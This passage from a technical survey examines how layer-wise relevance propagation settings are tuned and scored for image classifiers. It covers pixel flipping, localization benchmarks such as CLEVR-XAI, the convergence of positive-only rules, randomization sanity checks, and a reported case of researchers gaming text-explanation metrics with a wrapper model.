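Different versions of pixel flipping can also disagree about which map is best. Tomsett and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with six convolutional layers and no biases. The classifier reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. They flipped up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time, and replaced each with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

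Two of their methods are effectively LRP settings. On this network, multiplying the input by the gradient gives practically the same map as LRP-0, and deep Taylor decomposition corresponds to alpha 1, beta 0 in the hidden layers. They also scored sensitivity analysis, SHAP (a method that approximates Shapley values) and an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using the network.

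When the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced by the average colour, LRP-0 ranked first of all the methods, and alpha 1, beta 0 did poorly. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, LRP-0 ranked last, and the two best faithfulness scores went to alpha 1, beta 0 and the edge detector, whose map contains no information about the network.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. First, edge detectors and alpha 1, beta 0 both assign low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and painting these over with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Replacing the pixels along an edge also leaves the edge in place and only changes its contrast. Second, their score uses the class probability, which was above 0.99 for 59% of the test images. On such an image, removing the pixels that count against the class can hardly raise the probability, so finding them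 doesn't improve LRP-0's score. On the 1,600 images with a probability of at most 0.8, the methods with negative relevance did better than a random order, as they should.

The thesis on VGG-16 suggests the opposite. The smaller gamma in the tutorial preset scored better under least-relevant-first removal, whereas alpha 1, beta 0 acts like a very large gamma. The two experiments used different networks, image sizes, patch sizes and replacements, any of which could explain the disagreement.

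Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that has nothing to do with the alpha in LRP:

$$\alpha_K=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings on different images and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. A value of 1 means identical rankings on every image and 0 means random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. These are the values for the four methods other than the edge detector, with 100 pixels flipped for the two pixel-flipping scores:

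| Score | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most-relevant-first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least-relevant-first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation, one pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

A method that scores best on average can therefore easily score worse than another on a single photograph. Averages over many images vary much less, and with 10,000 test images their margins of error were very small. But a small margin of error shows only that the average is precise. Tomsett and colleagues similarly argue that a score must be reliable to be valid, but that a reliable score may still measure the wrong thing.

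Both AOPC scores probably depend partly on how sensitive the prediction for a given image is to removing any part of it. A good map produces a large drop when the most relevant parts are removed first and a small drop when the least relevant parts are removed first. If the scores measured only the quality of the map, images with a high AOPC in one order should tend to have a low one in the other. In that study, the correlation between the two scores was positive for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. This sensitivity matters less in a search over LRP settings, because every setting runs on the same images.

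They tested one network and warn that their results illustrate what can go wrong and don't apply to scores in general. But others have found similar conflicts. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* notes that different strategies for replacing pixels give conflicting rankings of explanation methods. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, describe replacements ranging from the average colour to inpainting, and treat the choice of replacement as separate from pixel flipping itself. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, seemingly innocent changes to a score's settings substantially changed the outcome across several datasets, networks and explanation methods. Anna Hedström, who led the work on the Quantus toolkit, has since turned to testing the scores themselves. In *The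 Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), she, Bommer and colleagues present MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying reliable scores.

### Raising a score without improving the explanation

A search makes any flaw in its score worse, because it picks the settings with the highest score regardless of why they score well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) showed how severe this problem can be for explanations of text classifiers.

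The explanations in their experiments highlight the 10% of words with the highest relevance, and two scores assess them. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, much like one large step of most-relevant-first pixel flipping. Sufficiency is the confidence on the highlighted words alone, minus the confidence on the whole text. If the classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is a positive review, and 40% confident once "like" and "acting is great" are removed, the comprehensiveness is 0.3.

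Hsia and colleagues raised both scores without changing the explanation method. They trained a second classifier to tell whole texts from highlighted words alone and from texts with the highlighted words missing, which is easy because the fragments don't read like normal writing. A wrapper around the original classifier then works as follows:

- If the input is a whole text, it returns the original answer.
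- If the input is only the highlighted words for some label, it returns a confidence of 1 for that label.
- If the highlighted words for a label are missing, it returns a confidence of 0 for that label.

On ordinary texts, the predictions stay the same and the explanations stay nearly the same. In the film review example, comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible value. The table shows average comprehensiveness on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

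| Explanation method | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Highlighting random words with the wrapper scores far higher than any real method without it. The results for random words are identical for both datasets, which may be a copying error. Sufficiency rose less, by 0.05 on film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ, because the classifier was already confident about the highlighted words. If the classifier's confidence on the whole text is $c$, comprehensiveness can't exceed $c$ and sufficiency can't exceed $1-c$, so their sum is at most 1. LIME with the wrapper reached that limit on BoolQ.

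The trick works by changing the model, so it doesn't carry over to LRP tuning. A search over gamma or epsilon leaves the network unchanged and can't train it to collapse whenever a patch is missing. But the score still depends on how the network behaves on inputs that nobody checks in ordinary use. An image classifier may already react badly to certain kinds of damage, and a search can find settings whose maps happen to put the places vulnerable to that damage first.

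This probably does more harm when the search controls more settings. Tuning two gamma values shared by whole blocks of layers can't produce an arbitrary order of 784 patches, because every candidate map comes from the same network by similar rules. Sixteen separate alphas allow more variation in the order, and an algorithm that optimized the order directly would allow the most.

A search can improve sparseness or average sensitivity without making the map more faithful. The same may be true of Zhang and colleagues' faithfulness score, if it is a covariance.

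Training the scoring model on damaged inputs doesn't prevent gaming either. EVAL-X, another way of scoring text explanations, uses a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, so the fragments it scores resemble its training data. Hsia and colleagues got optimal EVAL-X scores with explanations that only encode the predicted label. An explanation method could, for example, use one pattern of words to signal "positive" and another to signal "negative". LRP has too few settings to produce such a code, so this weakness matters less when tuning it.

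### When the network uses something other than the object

Localization scores avoid damaged images, but a faithful map scores badly if the network relied on something outside the marked object.

Suppose a network has learned to recognize horses partly by a photographer's watermark in the corner, because many of its training pictures of horses had one. The worked neuron, with contributions 3, −1 and 1, is its output for "horse". The first input is the watermark and the other two are parts of the horse. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 3, −1 and 1, which are exactly the LRP-0 relevances. But the Relevance Mass Accuracy for a box around the horse is 0 for LRP-0, 0.14 for gamma 1 and 0.25 for alpha 1, beta 0. A search on this score would choose alpha 1, beta 0, because it gives the watermark a smaller share of the relevance.

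In the earlier table of scores, the marked region was the first input, and LRP-0 scored best. Moving the marked region reverses the ranking, even though the network and its maps stay the same.

Arras and colleagues describe a map that is probably faithful but has a Mass Accuracy of 0.0. Their network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow ball. The relevance lay on a small brown cylinder nearby, which explains the wrong answer well, but the mask covered the ball. For this reason they scored maps only for questions the network answered correctly.

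But a right answer doesn't guarantee that the network used the object. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) study networks that are right for the wrong reason, like the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his examiner's body language. They note that such misleading cues almost always appear together with genuine features of the class and influence the network less than deliberately planted triggers do. Relevance is therefore likely to be split between the object and the cue, and the part on the cue lowers a localization score.

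The opposite error is also possible. In one of their test sets, some of the handwritten digits in one class are blue instead of white. A network that recognizes the class by its colour relies on the digit's own pixels, so a map that highlights the whole digit gets a perfect localization score even though the network ignored the digit's shape.

Tuning LRP for localization does the most harm when the maps are used to find such cues, which is also where LRP is most useful. Anders and colleagues look for them by statistically analysing large sets of relevance maps, from collections that include ImageNet and photographs of skin lesions. If LRP had been tuned for localization beforehand, the chosen settings would have been the ones that make these cues faintest.

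Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering its surroundings did, so on their photographs a localization score is a reasonable guide to a map's faithfulness for typical images. It is a poor guide for the unusual images that people most want explained. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognize a cow on a beach, and others that label an empty green landscape a "herd of sheep".

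### Fifty images, or sixty-four

Even a valid score can mislead if the search for settings uses too few images. Bermúdez Schettino tuned on 50 photographs and Zhang and colleagues on 64. The margin of error on an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so it is about 14 times as wide on 50 images as on the 10,000 that Tomsett and colleagues used. Comparisons between settings are more precise than this suggests.

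A larger worry is that the tuning images may not represent the ones the settings will later be used on. Tomsett and colleagues found that every score depended on the class. Frogs, for example, got better AOPCs than other classes in most-relevant-first order and worse ones in least-relevant-first order. Adding more axolotl images to the thesis would therefore have made its averages more precise, but it would not have shown whether the settings suit other classes. Zhang and colleagues used 64 random ImageNet images, which are more varied but cover at most 64 of the 1,000 classes.

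However, LRP has few settings compared with a network's millions of weights, and nearby values give similar maps. If the score is almost flat around its best value, a slightly wrong gamma barely lowers it. The risk of overfitting grows with the number of settings, so checking the result on held-out images matters more for the search over 16 separate values than for the search over two.

Scoring tuned settings on a separate set of images is standard practice elsewhere. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) used Bayesian optimization to tune explanation methods on one set of images and scored them on another. For their main benchmark, each set contained 2,000 of the 40,000 images. They didn't include LRP in the comparison.

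### Scenes with a known answer

The most direct test of a score or a setting is a task where the correct map is known in advance. Gjølbye and colleagues used such a task, as did Arras and colleagues. Of the two, only Arras and colleagues' benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, compares LRP settings.

The CLEVR-XAI dataset consists of 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects placed at random on a plain grey surface. The objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and they often partly hide one another. For 39,761 simple questions, such as what a particular ball is made of, exactly one object determines the answer, and the program that drew the scene also records which pixels belong to that object. Another 100,000 questions involve comparing, counting or locating objects, and these have several relevant objects.

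The network processes the image with a small convolutional network and the question with a text network, then compares pairs of image regions in fully connected layers. Arras and colleagues trained it on similar scenes from an older dataset, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

This test is much stricter than one that uses a box around the main object of a photograph, because a map has to single out the object in the question to score well. On average, the target covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so a map that spread relevance evenly would have a Mass Accuracy of about 0.03. A map that highlighted all objects equally would score roughly 0.16.

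| Setting or method | Mass Accuracy | Rank Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha 1, beta 0 in hidden layers, box rule at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Arras and colleagues describe the other LRP settings only in words. Adding the epsilon rule in the last three layers gave equal or slightly lower accuracy. Using it in all the fully connected layers gave consistently lower accuracy, and using it in every layer gave very poor accuracy. Merging batch normalization into the neighbouring layers didn't help.

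These results contradict some of the earlier ones. Composites beat single rules in the comparison by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, but here the simplest strategy, with a special rule only at the pixels, did best. With epsilon set to 0.001, "epsilon in every layer" is practically LRP-0. LRP-0 ranked first in most-relevant-first pixel flipping on the CIFAR-10 network and was close to the best setting for pruning convolutional networks, but it failed in the scenes with a known answer. Least-relevant-first pixel flipping ranked alpha 1, beta 0 higher, as CLEVR-XAI did, but it also ranked an edge detector among the best. This comparison therefore gives little reason to trust either order of removal, although the networks and images differ too much to settle the matter. A proper test would rank the same LRP settings on the same network twice, once by pixel flipping and once against the masks.

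CLEVR-XAI does show that tuning can help when the target is right. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, its inventors' recommended settings would have scored at least 0.10 lower in Mass Accuracy than the tuned ones. Integrated Gradients scored 0.27 with its usual black starting image and 0.71 with one of the average colour. For every method, much the same variant was best on both accuracy scores. Arras and colleagues add that a user normally has no known correct answer to tune against, and they think an ideal method would have nothing to tune.

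They chose the settings and reported the results on the same simple questions. They also applied the chosen settings to the complex questions, where LRP still came first on the strictest masks, with a Mass Accuracy of 0.82. This is only a partial check, because both kinds of questions use the same 10,000 images. But with a handful of LRP variants and almost 40,000 questions, there was little risk of overfitting.

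The benchmark still assumes that the network uses the object in the question. Arras and colleagues tested this with questions about colour, since only the object itself shows its colour. If the network often used other parts of the scene for the remaining questions, the maps' accuracy should be clearly higher on colour questions. It rose only from 0.85 to 0.87 for the best LRP setting, which was now tied for best with the composite that uses epsilon in the last three layers. This supports the assumption, but the test relies on the same maps that the benchmark evaluates. The network may also use shadows to judge an object's shape, and the masks leave shadows out.

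A map can also score below 1.0 because the network was uncertain of its answer. When Arras and colleagues kept only answers with a probability above 0.99999, the score of the best LRP setting rose from 0.85 to 0.90. They suggest that on harder questions the network is uncertain between objects, which spreads the relevance over several of them. If so, part of the missing 0.15 comes from the network's uncertainty rather than errors in the map, and tuning LRP until it scored 1.0 would make the maps less faithful.

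In the benchmark that Gjølbye and colleagues use, the known answer can exclude pixels that the network relies on. Its images contain simple block shapes in noise, and only the pixels of the shapes count as correct. When the noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, a network can use background pixels to estimate the noise and subtract it. These background pixels carry no information about the class but help remove noise from pixels that do, so statisticians call them suppressor variables.

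In the simplest version, one pixel is signal plus noise, $x_1=s+d$, another is noise alone, $x_2=d$, and the model computes $x_1-x_2$. With a signal of 2 and noise of 1, the contributions are 3 and −1 and the output is 2. LRP-0 gives the pixels 3 and −1, which matches the effect of removing each. Alpha 1, beta 0 gives them 2 and 0, which matches the ground truth that only the first pixel carries the signal. A search against that ground truth would therefore choose the setting that gives no relevance to a pixel the model uses. Even that setting fails to match the ground truth if the noise is −1, because both contributions are then 1 and every rule gives the noise pixel half of the relevance.

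## Do the tuned maps still depend on the model and the class?

The map explaining a network's "castle" score for a photograph should differ from the map explaining its "church" score. The map should also change if someone scrambles the network's weights. Of the scores used in the searches, only the random logit test checks whether the map depends on the class, and none checks whether it depends on the weights.

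Settings that do badly on both can still do well on several of the other scores. In the earlier examples, average sensitivity kept improving as gamma grew, and localization was best with alpha 1, beta 0 when the network relied on a watermark. In the VGG-13 grid, the best configurations for faithfulness, localization and sparseness all had a high gamma near the input. A high gamma brings the rule close to alpha 1, beta 0, which counts only positive contributions. Maps from such a rule can be nearly the same for every class.

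### Ten layers of positive shares

Under alpha 1, beta 0, neuron $k$ passes input $j$ the share $P_{jk}=z_{jk}^+/\sum_i z_{ik}^+$ of its relevance. The shares are never negative, and for each neuron they add up to 1. They depend on the weights and the activations, so they are the same for every class. If $R^{(0)}$ lists the relevances of the pixels and $R^{(n)}$ those of the output neurons, the whole backward pass is a product of matrices:

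$$R^{(0)}=P_1P_2\cdots P_n\,R^{(n)}$$

The class enters only through $R^{(n)}$, which holds the score of the explained class in one position and zeros everywhere else.

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix of shares:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column shows how one neuron divides its relevance. The first neuron passes 80% to the first input and 20% to the second. One class starts with a relevance of 1 on the first neuron, and another starts with 1 on the second. The table tracks the relevance that reaches the first input for each class and the cosine between the two maps.

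| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Difference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.6004 | 0.5994 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

The difference between the two maps halves at every layer, because 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten layers. Both maps approach (0.6, 0.4), which the matrix leaves unchanged.

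In any two-neuron layer whose columns add up to 1, the difference is multiplied by the gap between the two entries in the first row. If all entries lie between 0 and 1, that factor can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the two neurons have no input in common. Negative entries remove this limit. For example, the columns of a matrix with rows (1.6, −0.4) and (−0.6, 1.4) also add up to 1, but each layer with this matrix doubles the difference. A rule that keeps negative contributions can therefore keep the map dependent on the class, but it can also magnify small irregularities, which fits the speckle in maps from LRP-0.

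*When Explanations Lie*, by Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf, proves the general result that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, $c\gamma^\top$, as more matrices are multiplied together. The proof requires that the matrices settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only when they have no input in common. A rank-one matrix turns any starting vector $v$ into $c$ multiplied by the number $\gamma^\top v$. The choice of class can then change only the overall strength or sign of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes the difference in strength.

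The theorem covers infinite matrix products, but VGG-16 has only 16 weight layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with its layer sizes. The columns of the non-negative chains became identical, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. The simulation treated each convolution as acting on a single position. Real convolutions mix neighbouring positions, so the whole map converges more slowly than it does in fully connected layers.

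### Which rules converge

The theorem covers alpha 1, beta 0, Excitation Backprop and deep Taylor decomposition. It also covers the box rule, which produces no negative relevance either, so using that rule at the pixels doesn't solve the problem. The theorem doesn't apply to LRP-0, because in a ReLU network LRP-0 equals the input times the gradient, and the matrices multiplied to compute the gradient contain both positive and negative entries.

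The theorem doesn't cover alpha 2, beta 1, because that rule's matrices contain some negative entries. Sixt and colleagues tested such rules by passing two random draws of relevances back from a layer near the output and measuring the cosine similarity between the results. They used 200 images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with six layers of weights.

Nearly all the rules reached a cosine of at least 0.99, including alpha 2, beta 1. The exceptions were LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance mix. Alpha 5, beta 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50. Convergence did not require a deep network, since alpha 1, beta 0 had a median cosine above 0.999999 on the six-layer network.

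The same thing happened with real classes. One of their photographs shows a cat and a dog, and the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" under alpha 1, beta 0 were almost indistinguishable. Across all the images, they compared the map for the true class with the map for a random one using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8.

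Composites solve only part of the problem. Sixt and colleagues tested the composites of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, which use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the signed layers near the output could change how much relevance each region of the image received, but convergence began as soon as the alpha-beta rule applied, so the details within a region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite didn't prevent convergence across the whole image.

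### Localization scores miss the difference

Pahde and colleagues ran the random logit test on the presets discussed earlier. The table compares Excitation Backprop, which is positive-only in every layer, with the preset that uses epsilon in the fully connected layers and alpha 1, beta 0 in the convolutional layers. All the networks are canonized, and the images come from ImageNet.

| Network | Random logit, Excitation Backprop | Random logit, with epsilon | Rank Accuracy, Excitation Backprop | Rank Accuracy, with epsilon |
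|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

On VGG-16, Excitation Backprop produces practically the same map for any two classes. The other preset doesn't, yet both reach a Rank Accuracy of 0.71, so a search on localization alone would rank them equally. Their pixel flipping scores would differ only slightly.

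The two presets differ only in the rule for VGG-16's three fully connected layers. This agrees with the VGG-13 grid, where the random logit score depended mostly on gamma in the fully connected layers. Someone who tunes only the convolutional layers can therefore miss the setting that most affects how much the map depends on the class.

The scores don't reveal the problem because most ImageNet photographs show one main object. A map that highlights the object localizes well even if it would look the same for every class. Covering the object also lowers the class score, whichever class the map was meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues give the lack of competing objects as one reason the problem went unnoticed for so long. Another is that nobody knows the correct map, so people readily blame the network for a strange one.

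Photographs with two labelled objects would reveal maps that don't depend on the class. If a cat and a dog each receive half the relevance whichever class is explained, the Mass Accuracy can't be above 0.5 for either animal.

### When similar maps are correct

Two maps of the same photograph can also be alike because both correctly focus on the same object. Pahde and colleagues found that canonization tended to raise the random logit score, where higher is worse, and they attribute this to the maps becoming more focused on the object. For Excitation Backprop on DenseNet-121, canonization improved Rank Accuracy from 0.58 to 0.72 but worsened the random logit score from 0.75 to 0.89.

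Their results for the question-answering scenes of CLEVR-XAI are more extreme. The best setting used alpha 1, beta 0 in the hidden layers and the box rule at the pixels. It scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on the random logit test, so the map for the answer "metal" is practically the same as the map for "rubber".

That may be harmless for this task. If the question is what a sphere is made of, both answers depend on the sphere. The question also changes the network's activations, so the map can highlight a different object when the question changes. This kind of benchmark can identify a rule that shows which parts of the image the network used, but it can't test whether the rule separates evidence for one answer from evidence for another.

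*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which tests explanations of aerial and satellite images, describes a related difficulty. If a class present in the image influences the scores of both classes being compared, its region can dominate both maps. Water, for example, might count towards both "harbour" and "beach".

The test score also depends on the similarity formula. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces SSIM, the default in Quantus, with the absolute value of the Pearson correlation. With this formula, two maps with exactly opposite signs get a 1, the worst score. But in a photograph of a cat and a dog, each animal might lower the network's score for the other class, and then nearly opposite maps would be correct. The paper uses the test to check that maps respond to the class, not to measure faithfulness.

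### Randomizing the network from the output down

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of whether a map depends on the model. It replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compares each new map with the original. Randomizing the weights stops the network from making sensible predictions, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining the model's predictions. When Sixt and colleagues ran the test on VGG-16, maps from the converging methods still had an SSIM close to 1 with the originals even after randomization had reached the convolutional layers.

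Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking explanation methods by the randomization test. Five of the six researchers had helped to introduce LRP. They ran the randomization test and an occlusion test, a form of pixel flipping, on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The occlusion test replaced the 30 most relevant regions of each image with patches from a blurred copy and recorded the fall in the class probability.

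The two tests gave opposite rankings. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did poorly under randomization but clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients under occlusion. Occlusion has the usual weaknesses, which Binder and colleagues acknowledge, but it tests the trained network that people want explained, whereas randomization produces a network that nobody would use.

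These results are weaker evidence about positive-only rules than they seem. One LRP version sets beta separately for each neuron, so that the ratio of negative to positive relevance matches the ratio of negative to positive contributions. For the worked neuron with contributions 3, −1 and 1, this gives a beta of 1/3 and relevances of 3, −1 and 1, the same as LRP-0. The rule differs from LRP-0 when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because beta can't exceed 3. Its success under occlusion would therefore not support the positive-only rule, alpha 1, beta 0.

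Binder and colleagues offer two main reasons for the conflict. The first concerns noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the expected covariance isn't negative, no pair of maps can do better. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get the best score. They show the same for rank correlation and for squared error. LRP-0 may thus owe part of its good score to speckle.

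The second reason is that randomizing the layers near the output leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. Their theorem considers a neuron with new random weights that receives some large activations and some small ones. If each large activation is at least $K$ times any small one, the probability that the small ones together contribute more than the large ones, given that the large ones contribute positively, is at most

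$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{n_S/n_L}}\right),$$

where $n_S$ and $n_L$ are the numbers of small and large activations. With equal numbers and $K=10$, this is about 3%. With nine times as many small activations, it is about 9%. So the regions that strongly activated the intact layers will probably still dominate after randomization, and a faithful map of the randomized network should still highlight them.

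An example from Binder and colleagues with VGG-16 supports this. They randomized everything above layer 12 with five seeds and computed maps with a composite that lowered gamma from 1.0 near the input to 0.01 and used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. Faces, the outline of a fish and a flagstick kept their relevance, while grass and the surface of a lake remained irrelevant. If the intact layers don't respond to the lake, the layers above can't make the network respond to it, whatever their weights.

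Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, add to the effect. Randomizing one late layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores correlated with the original ones and hardly changed the map, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show whether randomization affects a map, but can't rank the methods that pass. This weakens one part of the case against positive-only rules. It doesn't affect the theorem about non-negative matrices or the evidence from the photograph of the cat and the dog, where the network was intact and only the class changed. Shared activations would explain some similarity between those two maps, but not a random logit score of 1.00. The point about noise also applies to the random logit test, because two unrelated noise maps have a low similarity. A search that minimized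 the random logit score could therefore produce noisy maps, so it is safer to use the test as a minimum requirement than as a target.

### A rival explanation and newer tests

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that rules such as alpha 1, beta 0 reproduce the part of the input that the network used rather than score how much each pixel counted. A ReLU neuron is active only if its weights point roughly the same way as its input. Adding up the weights of many active neurons, without negative terms to cancel them, therefore gives something close to the input. They prove this for a random network with one hidden layer. On a trained VGG-16, the maps for an image of a bird lose the leaves and branches in the background but keep the bird's edges.

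Zheng and colleagues tested their account by changing the weights in the output-side layers of VGG-16. Random weights left the maps largely as they were. Setting nearly all the weights to zero, which kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in the fully connected layers, changed the maps markedly. They take this as evidence against the matrix argument, which they read as predicting that no change near the output can affect the maps. But the theorem excludes matrices with zero or orthogonal columns, and deleting almost all the connections may push the network towards those cases. The experiment does show that positive-only maps depend on the model in some respects. They still depend on the input-side layers and on which neurons are connected.

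They also passed back relevance from only the largest 10% of activations in a layer, and then from only the smallest 10% of the non-zero ones. The two maps differed when the starting layer was near the input but not when it was near the output. They present this as evidence against the explanation by large activations. The result is also expected from the convergence argument, since the starting point matters less when more layers lie below it.

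Researchers were still using randomization in 2026, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on 565 test images and warns that maps can stay deceptively similar after randomization because some input structure and the scale of activations survive. Even its "full randomization" leaves the normalization layers and, in the transformer, the projection that computes the attention inputs at their trained values. A map that is the same everywhere gets a similarity of 0 by convention, so an empty explanation would pass the test.

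*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar failure for SplitLRP, a version of LRP for networks rewritten as a difference of two parts with non-negative weights. Randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 barely changed the maps, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a similarity of about 0.99 on a measure that compares edge directions. The paper attributes this to the non-negative weight matrices, which make the relevance values grow so large that changes in the last layers have little effect.

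### What the evolved settings would need to show

The evolutionary search by Zhang and colleagues allowed alpha values from 1 upwards, so the positive-only rule (alpha = 1) was at the edge of the search range. Average sensitivity, one of the three objectives, tends to favour values near that edge. The maps tuned for sensitivity and for faithfulness looked alike, possibly because both runs ended near alpha 1. But other settings could also produce maps that look alike, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the alphas they found.

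They show maps for competing classes, such as "French loaf" and "wine bottle" in one photograph, and these look clearly different. But before drawing each map, they subtracted the average map over all classes. In the example with ten layers, the two classes have maps of (0.6004, 0.3996) and (0.5994, 0.4006). Subtracting their average leaves about (0.0005, −0.0005) and (−0.0005, 0.0005). Once a program rescales the colours, the first map shows one input in full red and the other in full blue, and the second shows the reverse, although the original values differ by only 0.001.

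Sixt and colleagues examined an earlier method that subtracts the map for the other classes and concluded that it does not remove the convergence. The subtracted maps are therefore weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the tuned settings are strongly sensitive to the class. The size of the difference between the maps before subtraction would be much better evidence.

A convincing experiment would apply the random logit test to the original maps, using the alpha chosen for each layer. It would include untuned alpha 1, beta 0 and a composite for comparison, and preferably use photographs with two labelled objects. This would add almost no computation to the search. Randomizing the layers near the output would add a pass-or-fail check on whether the maps depend on those layers at all.

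## Can a practitioner obtain whatever map they expect?

Someone who explains a "castle" prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) usually expects the map to highlight the castle. If the first map puts relevance on the sky, they can raise gamma, switch rules or change the colour scale. These changes can't produce every possible map, but they produce enough different ones for a user to pick the one that looks right. It is harder to establish whether people pick maps this way, because nobody seems to have observed them doing it with LRP.

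### What the rules can't do

The worked example, a neuron with contributions of 3, −1 and 1 and a relevance of 3, shows that a single rule leaves the practitioner little freedom. The table gives the relevance each input can receive as the rule's parameter increases from zero.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 3 down to 0 | −1 up to 0 | 1 down to 0 |
| Gamma | 3 down to 2.25 | −1 up to 0 | 1 down to 0.75 |
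| Alpha-beta, as beta rises | 2.25 upwards, no limit | 0 downwards, no limit | 0.75 upwards, no limit |

Changing gamma moves the second input's relevance only between −1 and 0. Raising beta can make it arbitrarily negative. For example, with alpha 11 and beta 10, the three inputs get 24.75, −30 and 8.25. No value of epsilon, gamma or beta makes the second input's relevance positive. Every rule in the table gives the first input exactly three times as much relevance as the third, so none of them can make the third look more important than the first.

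The flat and box rules, which composites normally use only in layers near the pixels, do make the second input's relevance positive. The flat rule gives each input a relevance of 1. If the inputs are pixels that each equal 1, with a possible range of −2 to 2, and their weights are 3, −1 and 1, the box rule gives them relevances of 2.08, 0.23 and 0.69.

In a full network, even gamma can change the sign of an input's relevance, because the input feeds many neurons and its relevance is the sum of what they pass back. Suppose a second neuron also has a relevance of 3 and receives contributions of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 from the same inputs. All its contributions are positive, so it passes 0.5 to the second input whatever gamma is. The neuron in the worked example passes that input −1 at gamma 0, −0.6 at gamma 0.5 and −0.43 at gamma 1, so the input's total relevance is −0.5, −0.1 and +0.07 respectively.

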